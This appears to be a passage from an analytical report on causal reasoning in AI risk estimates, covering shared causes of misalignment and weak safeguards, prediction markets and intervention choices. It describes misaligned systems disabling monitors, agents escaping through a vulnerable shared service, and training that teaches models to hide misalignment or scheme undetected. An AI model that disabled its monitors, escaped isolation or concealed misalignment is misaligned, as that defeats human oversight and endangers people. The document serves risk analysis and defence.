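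Differences between countries might help separate a direct link from a shared cause. Suppose one country requires developers to run their monitors on separate computers that the monitored systems can't reach. If misaligned systems were damaging the monitors, the correlation between misalignment and monitor failure should shrink or disappear there. If carelessness was causing both, the correlation should remain, because careless developers can still build poor monitors on separate computers. But countries that pass such laws may differ in other ways. There are also only a few leading AI companies, and they hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so comparing six of them may provide much less evidence than six independent cases would.

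### Changes made for unrelated reasons

The most convincing evidence would come from an event that makes some systems misaligned for reasons unconnected with their safeguards. Suppose a supplier accidentally sends a random half of its customers corrupted training data that makes their AI systems misaligned. Careful and careless developers are equally likely to receive it, so if safeguards fail more often among those who did, misalignment is probably the reason.

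The analyst should compare everyone who received the corrupted data with everyone who didn't. Careful developers might notice the problem and discard the data, so looking only at those who used it would again mix the effect of carelessness with the effect of the data.

Researchers can also train models to misbehave, as Hubinger and colleagues did with backdoors. They could run such a model and an ordinary one under identical, realistic monitors and test whether the misbehaving model weakens the monitors. This would measure the direct link on a small scale, but the result might not hold for more capable systems, which could find ways around the monitors that the test model did not.

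### Asking what happens if A comes from outside

If there is no suitable event or experiment, an analyst can still ask how likely B would be if something outside the system of causes made A hold. Under the shared cause, this doesn't change the chance that alignment is hard, so the hard and easy states keep their original weights:

P(B|do(A)) = Σ P(d) × P(B|d) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

With only a direct link from misalignment to the safeguards, P(B|do(A)) is 0.68, the same as P(B|A). A value between 0.5 and 0.68 would suggest both a direct link and a shared cause. The value is also 0.5 if the correlation comes only from selection, so an analyst has to check for selection separately.

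Forecasters can answer two versions of the question:

- **If we learn A:** "Suppose you learn that the first widely deployed advanced AI systems are misaligned. How likely is it that the safeguards around them are too weak to stop a misaligned system?"
- **If something causes A:** "Suppose an outsider secretly alters the training of these systems so that they become misaligned, using a method that would work against any developer. The systems then behave like other misaligned systems. How likely is it that the safeguards around them are too weak to stop a misaligned system?"

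The awkward details in the sabotage question are necessary. Without the phrase "against any developer", forecasters could reasonably take the sabotage as a sign of poor security, and therefore of weak safeguards. The outsider has to act secretly because known sabotage would alarm people more than ordinary misalignment might. The altered systems have to behave like other misaligned systems so that they are equally likely to damage safeguards or give a warning.

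A forecaster who answers 68% and then 50% probably has a shared cause in mind, while one who answers 68% to both is thinking of a direct link. But some forecasters may just repeat their first answer, so it may be better to put each question to a separate group. Either way, the answers only show what forecasters believe about the causes.

### What conditional forecasts and prediction markets measure

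Conditional forecasts usually estimate how likely something is once we learn that A has happened, even when people want to know what would follow if they caused A. Prediction markets show why. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels the trades and returns the money unless a stated condition holds.

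*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, discusses a 2022 market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. The link could be direct, because NATO and Russian aircraft might clash over the zone. Dynomight thought this was probably the right interpretation, but noted that a declaration might also show that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. Traders who bet on what would follow a declaration win or lose money only if it happens, so they have to consider everything it would reveal.

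Dynomight returned to the problem in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, using vitamin D as an example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that vitamin D has at most a small benefit. Someone betting on whether a stranger will die within a year should still estimate a lower chance of death if the stranger's vitamin D level is high.

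The essay criticized futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to use conditional markets to make decisions. A company's board might compare the expected share price if it fires the chief executive with the expected price if it doesn't. A falling share price can lead to a firing, so the board could ask about a firing next week and the share price six months later. This deals with the price's influence on the firing, but not with shared causes. If the chair hates the chief executive enough to push for a firing and also damage the company, a firing could predict a lower price even if the replacement would do a better job.

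Using the market to make the decision can add a selection effect. Dynomight imagined two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts on both that pay $1 for heads. The organiser reveals what kind of coin B is, then flips only the coin with the higher price. If B always lands tails, its price falls and the organiser cancels the trades on it. Trades on B therefore stand only when it always lands heads, which makes a contract on B worth close to $1. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that a user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market and traders pushed coin B to about 90%. The article also objects that the set-up is artificial, since people rarely learn a real policy's exact odds just before deciding on it.

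Hanson accepted in his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, that the prices in the coin example were badly biased. He blamed a sequence in which traders set a price, new information appears, and someone then uses that information to decide. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues more generally that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision depends on information that the prices lack. He therefore proposes letting decision-makers trade and announcing clearly when a decision is about to be made. If the timing is uncertain, a market could include "wait" as a third option.

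Hanson also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. Dynomight would cancel the trades most of the time, but occasionally let them stand and decide by coin flip. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes doing this as rarely as 0.1% of the time. Traders would then care only about what the action causes, because a random choice reveals nothing about the person making it. A commenter on that post pointed out that the method works only for actions by people who agree to take part.

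Hanson's remedies look reasonable for a board that controls its own decision, but they help little with the steps in an AI risk argument. Developers don't usually choose misalignment, and nobody should deploy misaligned systems at random to improve a forecast. A market on B given A would therefore reflect whatever misalignment is evidence of among its causes, such as alignment being difficult.

This isn't a fault when estimating the joint probability. The chain rule uses the chance of B if we learn A, so an analyst who trusts the market can multiply P(A) by the market's price without further adjustment. The price is misleading only if someone uses it to predict how preventing misalignment would affect the safeguards.

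### Correlated answers from Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess Carlsmith's report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their probabilities for each step. A forum writer later converted these probabilities to log odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of the six steps. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, so reviewers who gave a high probability to one step tended to give high probabilities to others. If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of 13 or more being positive would be about 0.4%.

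The writer told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The correlations aren't independent, since the answers for each step go into five of them. The 0.4% is the chance of getting this result if there were no real pattern, not the chance that there is no real pattern. The writer also asked whether they would have included the matrix if it hadn't supported their argument, which is a fair worry about selection.

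There were also only about a dozen reviewers. The writer left one out and assigned another, Nate Soares, about 97% for each of steps 2 and 3 and 98% for each of steps 4 to 6. In such a small group, one person with very high answers could raise all ten correlations among those five steps.

Even a larger and cleaner matrix would only describe how the reviewers differ, not how the events are linked. Suppose every reviewer gave 50% to A and 68% to B given A. Their answers wouldn't vary, so the matrix would show no correlation, even though all the reviewers thought the steps were dependent. Conversely, as with Bates's survey, differences in temperament could make the answers correlated even if the steps were independent.

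The writer suggested that general beliefs affect several answers at once. For example, reviewers who expect sudden changes in technology may think both that alignment will be hard and that AI could take over quickly. This belief would be a shared cause of their answers. We can't tell from the matrix whether sudden changes would really make both steps more likely, because that depends on the technology.

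The forecasting company Good Judgment later collected estimates from 21 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and published each person's figures. Anyone could repeat the calculation with those figures, but the result would still only show whether another group's answers tend to rise and fall together.

### Opposite influences that cancel

Two steps can be causally connected even if they are uncorrelated. Suppose, as before, that misalignment has a probability of 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. Safeguards also tend to be weaker when alignment is hard, but misalignment now makes people more cautious. This lowers the chance that safeguards are too weak from 0.8 to 0.375 in hard cases, and from 0.2 to 0.1 in easy ones. If hard and easy cases are equally likely, the shared cause and the direct link cancel out, and the two steps are uncorrelated.

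| | Misaligned systems | Safeguards too weak around them | Other systems | Safeguards too weak around them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard | 40 | 15 (37.5%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Alignment easy | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All cases | 50 | 16 (32%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Overall, the safeguards are too weak in 32% of cases whether or not the systems are misaligned. The shared cause makes misalignment and weak safeguards more likely to occur together, the direct link makes them less likely to, and the two effects cancel exactly. Yet P(B|do(A)), the chance of weak safeguards if something outside caused misalignment, is 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.24. If something outside prevented misalignment, the chance would be 0.5.

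Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which is the correct joint probability. But the correlation reappears once the analyst learns that alignment is hard. In those 50 cases, misalignment has a probability of 0.8 and weak safeguards 0.46, so multiplying gives about 0.37, while the true figure is 0.30.

The philosopher Germund Hesslow introduced a classic example involving birth control pills in 1976. Weinberger explains in *Path-Specific Effects* that the pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy. A study that measured only the total effect could find little or no effect, even if both influences were strong.

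Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that such cancellation doesn't happen, an assumption called faithfulness. Exact cancellation needs a coincidence. If the 0.375 were 0.45, the safeguards would be too weak around 38% of misaligned systems and 32% of the others. But a few dozen cases would be too few to detect that difference reliably, so influences that nearly cancel can be just as misleading in practice. Cancellation may also be less of a coincidence when people are trying to control a risk, because developers who strengthen their safeguards until the remaining danger looks acceptable could produce something close to it.

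### Events that happen at most once

The running example uses 100 comparable cases, but there will be only one first generation of widely deployed advanced AI systems. Nobody can count how often its safeguards are too weak when it is misaligned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes type causation, between kinds of event, from token causation, between particular events. Most of the tests need repeated cases, so they are better suited to claims about types. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* notes a similar difficulty for theories that define causes through regular patterns, since an unrepeatable event has no pattern.

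Investigators might still discover what happened in the single case. For example, they might find logs of a misaligned system switching off a monitor that had been working well. This would be strong evidence of a direct link on that occasion, but it wouldn't establish how likely the sabotage had been beforehand, or whether the monitor would soon have failed anyway because alignment was hard.

A conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition occurs. If the first advanced systems turn out not to be misaligned, nobody can check a forecast of how well the safeguards would have worked against misaligned ones. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes the condition that occurs from the counterfactual ones, which nobody can observe. Its example is climate forecasts for several pollution scenarios, only one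 of which can come true.

Analysts can study events that repeat, such as laboratory tests and smaller incidents, but they have to judge how far the results apply to more capable systems. They can also give each explanation a probability instead of choosing one. Suppose an analyst gives the shared cause 50%, the direct link 30% and selection 20%. The joint probability is 0.34 under the first two explanations and 0.25 under selection, so the weighted average is about 0.32. The chance of weak safeguards if something outside made the systems misaligned is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.55. Evidence favoring a direct link over a shared cause would raise the 0.55 but leave the 0.32 unchanged.

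## Where to intervene under each causal structure

Anyone trying to lower the joint probability in the running example needs to know whether a shared cause or a direct link produced the correlation, because an action that halves the risk under one explanation may do nothing under the other. An analyst who only wants to calculate the probability can ignore the difference, since both explanations give 0.34. People can act on the shared cause, on one of the steps, on the link between them, or on the rules that decide which systems and developers go ahead.

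### The same action under different explanations

Suppose researchers invent a training technique that prevents misalignment where alignment is easy and does nothing where it is hard, cutting the number of misaligned systems from 50 in 100 to 40. If the difficulty of alignment is a shared cause of misalignment and weak safeguards, safeguards were too weak in only two of the ten cases the technique fixes, so the joint probability of both failures falls only from 0.34 to 0.32. Safeguards are too weak for 32 of the 40 systems that are still misaligned, so P(B|A) rises from 0.68 to 0.80. An analyst who multiplied the new 0.4 by the old 0.68 would get 0.27 and credit the technique with more than three times its real effect.

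If misaligned systems damage their safeguards and there is no shared cause, 0.27 is correct. The ten systems would then have been as likely as any other misaligned system to end up with weak safeguards, so fixing those ten removes a proportionate share of the risk.

A technique that prevented ten cases of misalignment where alignment is hard would lower the joint probability to 0.26, even with a shared cause. Researchers can most easily test a technique on tasks where they can check the results, and those may well be the easy cases. Good results there could lead them to greatly overestimate how much the technique reduces the risk. In the six-step example, preventing the first step in every easy case would lower the total of 13.1% by less than 0.01 percentage points.

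The next table gives the joint probability after each of three actions. It assumes that difficulty always affects misalignment, but affects the safeguards only in the shared-cause column.

| Action | Shared cause | Misaligned systems damage safeguards | Independent steps, skewed choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Prevent misalignment where alignment is easy | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
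| Stop AI systems from reaching their safeguards | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Cut the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 25% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

An analyst who can't tell which explanation is right can still compare the actions by their average effects. With the weights used earlier (50% for the shared cause, 30% for the direct link and 20% for selection), the training technique lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points, protecting the safeguards lowers it by about 5, and reducing the chance that alignment is hard lowers it by about 12. The entire benefit of protecting the safeguards comes from the direct link, which has only a 30% chance of being the right explanation. Protecting them might still be the best use of a limited budget, because engineers know how to do it, while perhaps nobody knows how to make alignment easier.

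### Causes people can change and facts they can only learn

The last row of the table could describe researchers making alignment easier or finding evidence that it was never as hard as they feared. In the second case, the estimate falls from 0.34 to 0.19 even though nobody has made the world safer.

Research that only reveals how hard alignment is won't, on average, lower the estimate. A perfectly reliable study would have an even chance of finding that alignment is hard, which would raise the joint probability to 0.64, or easy, which would lower it to 0.04, so the average would still be 0.34. The study reduces risk only if people act on it. If developers would wait after learning that alignment was hard, and waiting halved the risk in that case to 0.32, the average would fall to 0.18.

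The difficulty of alignment depends partly on what developers choose to build. The proposed Scientist AI, for example, would pursue no goals and is meant to be easier to align. But some of the difficulty probably comes from facts about machine learning that laws and funding can't change.

Competition is a clearer example of a shared cause that people can change. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race in which each developer could gain vast rewards but bears only part of the risk it creates. A hurried developer may spend too little on both alignment and safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements in response to a rival's behaviour. The clause shows how one developer's haste can spread to another.

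If fierce competition were the shared cause in the running example, an agreement that halved its probability would lower the joint probability to 0.19. A single company spending more on alignment would change only one step, and only for its own systems.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that the leading companies act together to slow development, while governments change the companies' incentives and make them easier to monitor. OpenAI promises detailed proposals later. In another policy statement, it says it will develop voluntary standards with other companies, whether or not governments help, and will argue for compatible international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

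Measures that change incentives look more promising than voluntary standards, because a company that signs a voluntary standard still gains by being first. Common standards could also create a new shared cause. If every developer relies on the same approved test, a flaw in that test can mislead them all.

### Keeping a misaligned system away from its safeguards

If the correlation comes from sabotage, the best place to intervene is the direct link between the steps. In the direct-link example, sabotage accounted for 18 of the 34 joint failures, so preventing it lowers the joint probability to 0.16, even though the number of misaligned systems stays the same.

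Designing better safeguards without protecting them helps much less. Suppose better design cuts the share of safeguards that are initially too weak from 32% to 22%, but misaligned systems still disable about half of the rest. The joint probability falls only to 0.32, because the systems disable many of the safeguards that the engineers improved.

Some of the changes OpenAI made after its agents broke into Hugging Face act on this link. The company now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. It is also removing vulnerable shared services, like the one its agents used to get out. It has designed its network controls so that breaking into one service shouldn't by itself give a system access to the internet or to other internal networks.

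Isolation would not help when safeguards are weak because alignment is difficult. A monitor that can't recognise deception will still miss it when run on a separate computer. In that case developers need safeguards that work even when alignment is hard, such as limits on what a system can access, because these don't require anyone to understand the system's aims.

OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A misaligned model might then be guarding the boundary, which could restore the link that isolation cuts.

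### Training that hides misalignment

In the earlier example where 60% of misaligned systems were visibly misaligned and people usually responded, the joint probability was 0.22. Now suppose developers train the visibly misaligned systems until they behave well, and that this fixes half of them and teaches the other half to hide their misalignment.

| Out of 100 systems | Before training | After training |
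|---|---|---|
| Visibly misaligned | 30 | 0 |
| Misaligned but hidden | 20 | 35 |
| Not misaligned | 50 | 65 |
| Misaligned, with safeguards that are too weak | 22 | 28 |

Misalignment has fallen from 50% to 35%, but the remaining cases are all hidden, so a developer who looked only for visible misbehaviour would find none. The joint probability of misalignment and weak safeguards has risen to 0.28, because safeguards are too weak for 80% of hidden cases and only 20% of visible ones. Fixing a visible case removes a 20% chance of misalignment with weak safeguards, while hiding one raises that chance by 60 percentage points. The risk therefore rises unless training fixes at least three systems for every one it hides.

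The order in which developers act also matters. If they strengthened the safeguards when they first saw the misbehaviour, and kept them strong after training, the 15 newly hidden systems would still have only a 20% chance of weak safeguards, and the joint probability would fall to 0.19. The danger comes from developers treating good behaviour after training as a reason not to strengthen the safeguards, or to weaken them again.

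Several experiments suggest that training can hide misbehaviour as well as remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for misalignment that spreads from bad training examples. The models could pass standard tests and still misbehave in contexts that resembled those examples, though less often than without the remedies. The experiments were small and artificial. An Anthropic paper from 2025 found a similar pattern in a model that had learned to cheat. Safety training produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in tasks where the model acted as an agent, according to the abstract that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*.

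This kind of misalignment can stay hidden even if the model doesn't plan to deceive anyone, because a model that misbehaves only in unusual contexts can pass ordinary tests and leave its developer without warning.

Deliberate concealment is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes work with the evaluator Apollo Research on models that pretend to be aligned, reports that training cut covert actions in their tests about thirtyfold. Deception fell by only about half in a separate set of more realistic conversations, though OpenAI cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable. The trained models also became better at recognising tests, which by itself can make them behave well. OpenAI acknowledges that training may remove scheming or teach a model to conceal it, and that both outcomes look the same from outside. OpenAI's *Detecting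 misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for visibly bad intentions prevented some cheating, but a monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

These results make the example plausible, but we can't tell from them whether real training fixes three systems for every one whose misalignment it hides. To measure this ratio, a developer needs to detect misalignment with methods that weren't used in training, such as held-out tests or tools that examine a model's internal activity.

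### Better detection and plans agreed in advance

Better detection can lower the risk without aligning any more systems. If the share of misaligned systems that are visibly misaligned rises from 60% to 80%, the joint probability falls from 0.22 to 0.16. The size of the drop depends on how often people respond effectively to visible cases. In the earlier version, where they did so about a third of the time, the same improvement would lower the joint probability only from 0.32 to 0.29.

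A plan agreed in advance can make a response more likely by removing one of the decisions the response depends on. In that version, decision-makers had a 70% chance of success at each of three stages. If a plan made action automatic once they accepted the evidence, two stages would remain. The chance of an effective response would then rise from 34% to 49%, and the joint probability would fall from 0.32 to 0.28.

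OpenAI's new rule on the most serious alerts goes further, because staff no longer have to be convinced that something is wrong before they pause an activity. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for safety cases also cover how to investigate misalignment incidents. A pause gives a developer time, but the developer needs an investigation to learn what to change.

Frequent false alarms would make such a rule burdensome, and staff might start taking fewer alerts seriously. A company can also abandon its own plan, as Anthropic did with its commitments to pause, so plans that must withstand competitive pressure probably need outside enforcement.

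### The Crucial Scenario

Cappelen and colleagues take the value of visible failure much further. In their Crucial Scenario, a company builds an AI system in 2030 that can destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, there is no accident that might have led to a ban, and AI development continues. In 2040, companies release a more powerful system that bypasses the 2030 safety technology and destroys humanity.

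Much AI safety research aims to prevent accidents. Accident leveraging instead means working to raise the chance that an accident or near miss leads to a ban on dangerous research. People who favour leveraging may prefer laws that hold companies liable after an accident to licences that companies need before a release, since liability prevents fewer accidents. They should also blame the industry as a whole rather than a few bad companies.

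The paper says that preventing a particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, but that prevention still spares people the direct harm. It doesn't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue by analogy with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would make the fall worse. Similarly, safety measures could delay the first serious AI failure until the systems are powerful enough to do far more damage. They present this as a puzzle and consider several replies, including that people might learn from a failure or limit its damage. The argument assumes that a serious failure is certain, so it doesn't apply if good safety work can prevent one altogether.

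The Crucial Scenario doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does require the accident to make a ban considerably more likely. Suppose the later catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if the city survives, destroying the city has a 20% chance of leading to a ban, and a ban halves the later risk. If the accident affects the later risk only through a ban, it would lower that risk from 10% to 9%. One percentage point is a large reduction in the chance of extinction, and in a simple count of expected deaths it would outweigh the loss of a small city.

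The whole benefit would disappear if the accident raised the later risk from 10% to just 11.25% in the cases where no ban follows. This could easily happen if, for example, frightened governments raced to build AI weapons. Nobody can estimate these effects precisely enough to know whether the accident would help, while the deaths in the city are certain. There is also reason to doubt the 20%, because responses to AI misbehaviour so far have mostly been delays and better monitoring.

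Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, also object on moral grounds. They doubt that it is morally permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They share the practical doubts about warning shots, and add that campaigners would struggle to use an accident convincingly if they had done nothing to prevent it.

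Cappelen and colleagues replied that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They want to put more resources into turning accidents that do happen into effective policy. They also deny that leveraging accidents means allowing them in the morally relevant sense, even if it makes them more likely. That defence works for preparing draft laws or public campaigns, but it works less well for someone who chooses liability over licensing partly because liability prevents fewer accidents.

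Prevention and leveraging also conflict less than the scenario suggests. If a system tries to destroy a city and fails, the result is a near miss, which the paper's definition of leveraging includes. Investigators could publish what happened, and campaigners could use it to argue for a ban, even though the city survived. Near misses don't always make people more careful, but that is a reason to keep the safety technology and improve the response to near misses.

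Sterri and Skjelbred suggest seeking a ban through a different kind of harm, the unrest that would follow if AI rapidly replaced workers. Job losses are harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and labour movements might coordinate across borders. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under an old law inspired partly by worries about jobs. Unrest in one country would do little to change policy in another. Rapid automation would also make economies more dependent on AI, which would make a ban harder to introduce.

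### When a ban fails

Grossi points out that trying to ban powerful AI could weaken later layers of protection. In his scenario, a warning shot leads to a ban, and AI research loses its funding. Somebody eventually builds extremely powerful AI anyway, mostly by having AI systems improve themselves. People then understand these systems poorly and have only outdated methods for overseeing them. He compares this with nuclear power, arguing that accidents slowed research into safer reactors and left people relying on older designs. He adds that a powerful AI might treat people as a threat after learning from history that they had tried to prevent its existence.

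We can estimate how much this matters with the four-layer model, where each layer has a 50% chance of success. If nobody tries to ban powerful AI, three layers remain and the risk of destruction is 12.5%. Suppose people do try, with a 50% chance of success, but a failed attempt lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 40%. The risk is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 7.5%.

Attempting a ban is still much safer than not attempting one. With the same damage to oversight, an attempt would raise the risk only if its chance of success were below about 17%. If a failed ban also lowered the chance of alignment from 50% to 40%, that threshold would rise to about 31%. Grossi's objection is therefore strongest against a ban that is unlikely to last, such as one that only a few countries adopt.

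The damage also depends on what the ban covers. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a long ban could stall or stigmatise alignment research, but suggest that its supporters might allow that research to continue while freezing the most advanced capabilities. Governments could also keep funding oversight. Continuing this work would be difficult if researchers needed the most capable systems to test their methods, but it would probably prevent much of the decline in Grossi's scenario.

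### Who may deploy, and which systems may pass

A licence changes which developers can release a system. In the earlier example, two of the ten developers with unsafe systems are careless. Together, those two make an average of 0.6 mistaken releases, of which 0.48 have weak safeguards. The other eight together make an average of 0.4, of which 0.12 have weak safeguards.

If a regulator refuses licences to the two careless developers, only the 0.4 and the 0.12 remain. Excluding a fifth of the developers prevents four-fifths of the combined failures, because carelessness affects both steps. The regulator must identify the careless developers in advance, which may be difficult if they also write the most reassuring documents.

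Governments can also restrict who uses a system, as with the customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6 that Stan reported. If officials chose customers with strong safeguards of their own, a misaligned model would less often be used where safeguards are weak, though the approval process wouldn't make the model better aligned.

The choice of tests matters too. In the earlier testing example, a test that blocked every visible case left about 23% of released systems both misaligned and poorly guarded, compared with 22% without the test. The test hardly changes this figure because people would have dealt with most of the visible cases after release, though catching them earlier would still prevent harm in the meantime. A second test that caught half of the hidden cases would lower the figure to 13%.

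Developers can also learn from the systems that fail. If they treated each failure as a warning about all their systems, and this lowered the chance of weak safeguards around the hidden cases from 80% to 60%, the first test alone would reduce the figure to 17%.

Changing which stories people tell does not directly change the risk. If the writers in the earlier example published more mixed scenarios, readers' estimates would move from 0.34 towards 0.25, but the risk itself would stay at 0.25.

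Stories can still change the risk indirectly, by changing what people do. Grossi calls it "reflexivity" when people's assessment of a risk affects the risk itself. A reader who took the 0.34 as evidence of sabotage might spend heavily on isolating safeguards that no system was attacking, and have less left for alignment.

A law requiring companies to report incidents would give analysts a less biased sample, which would improve their estimates without changing the risk. Other developers would also learn about misalignment that a company might otherwise have kept secret, and the risk would fall if they strengthened their safeguards in response.
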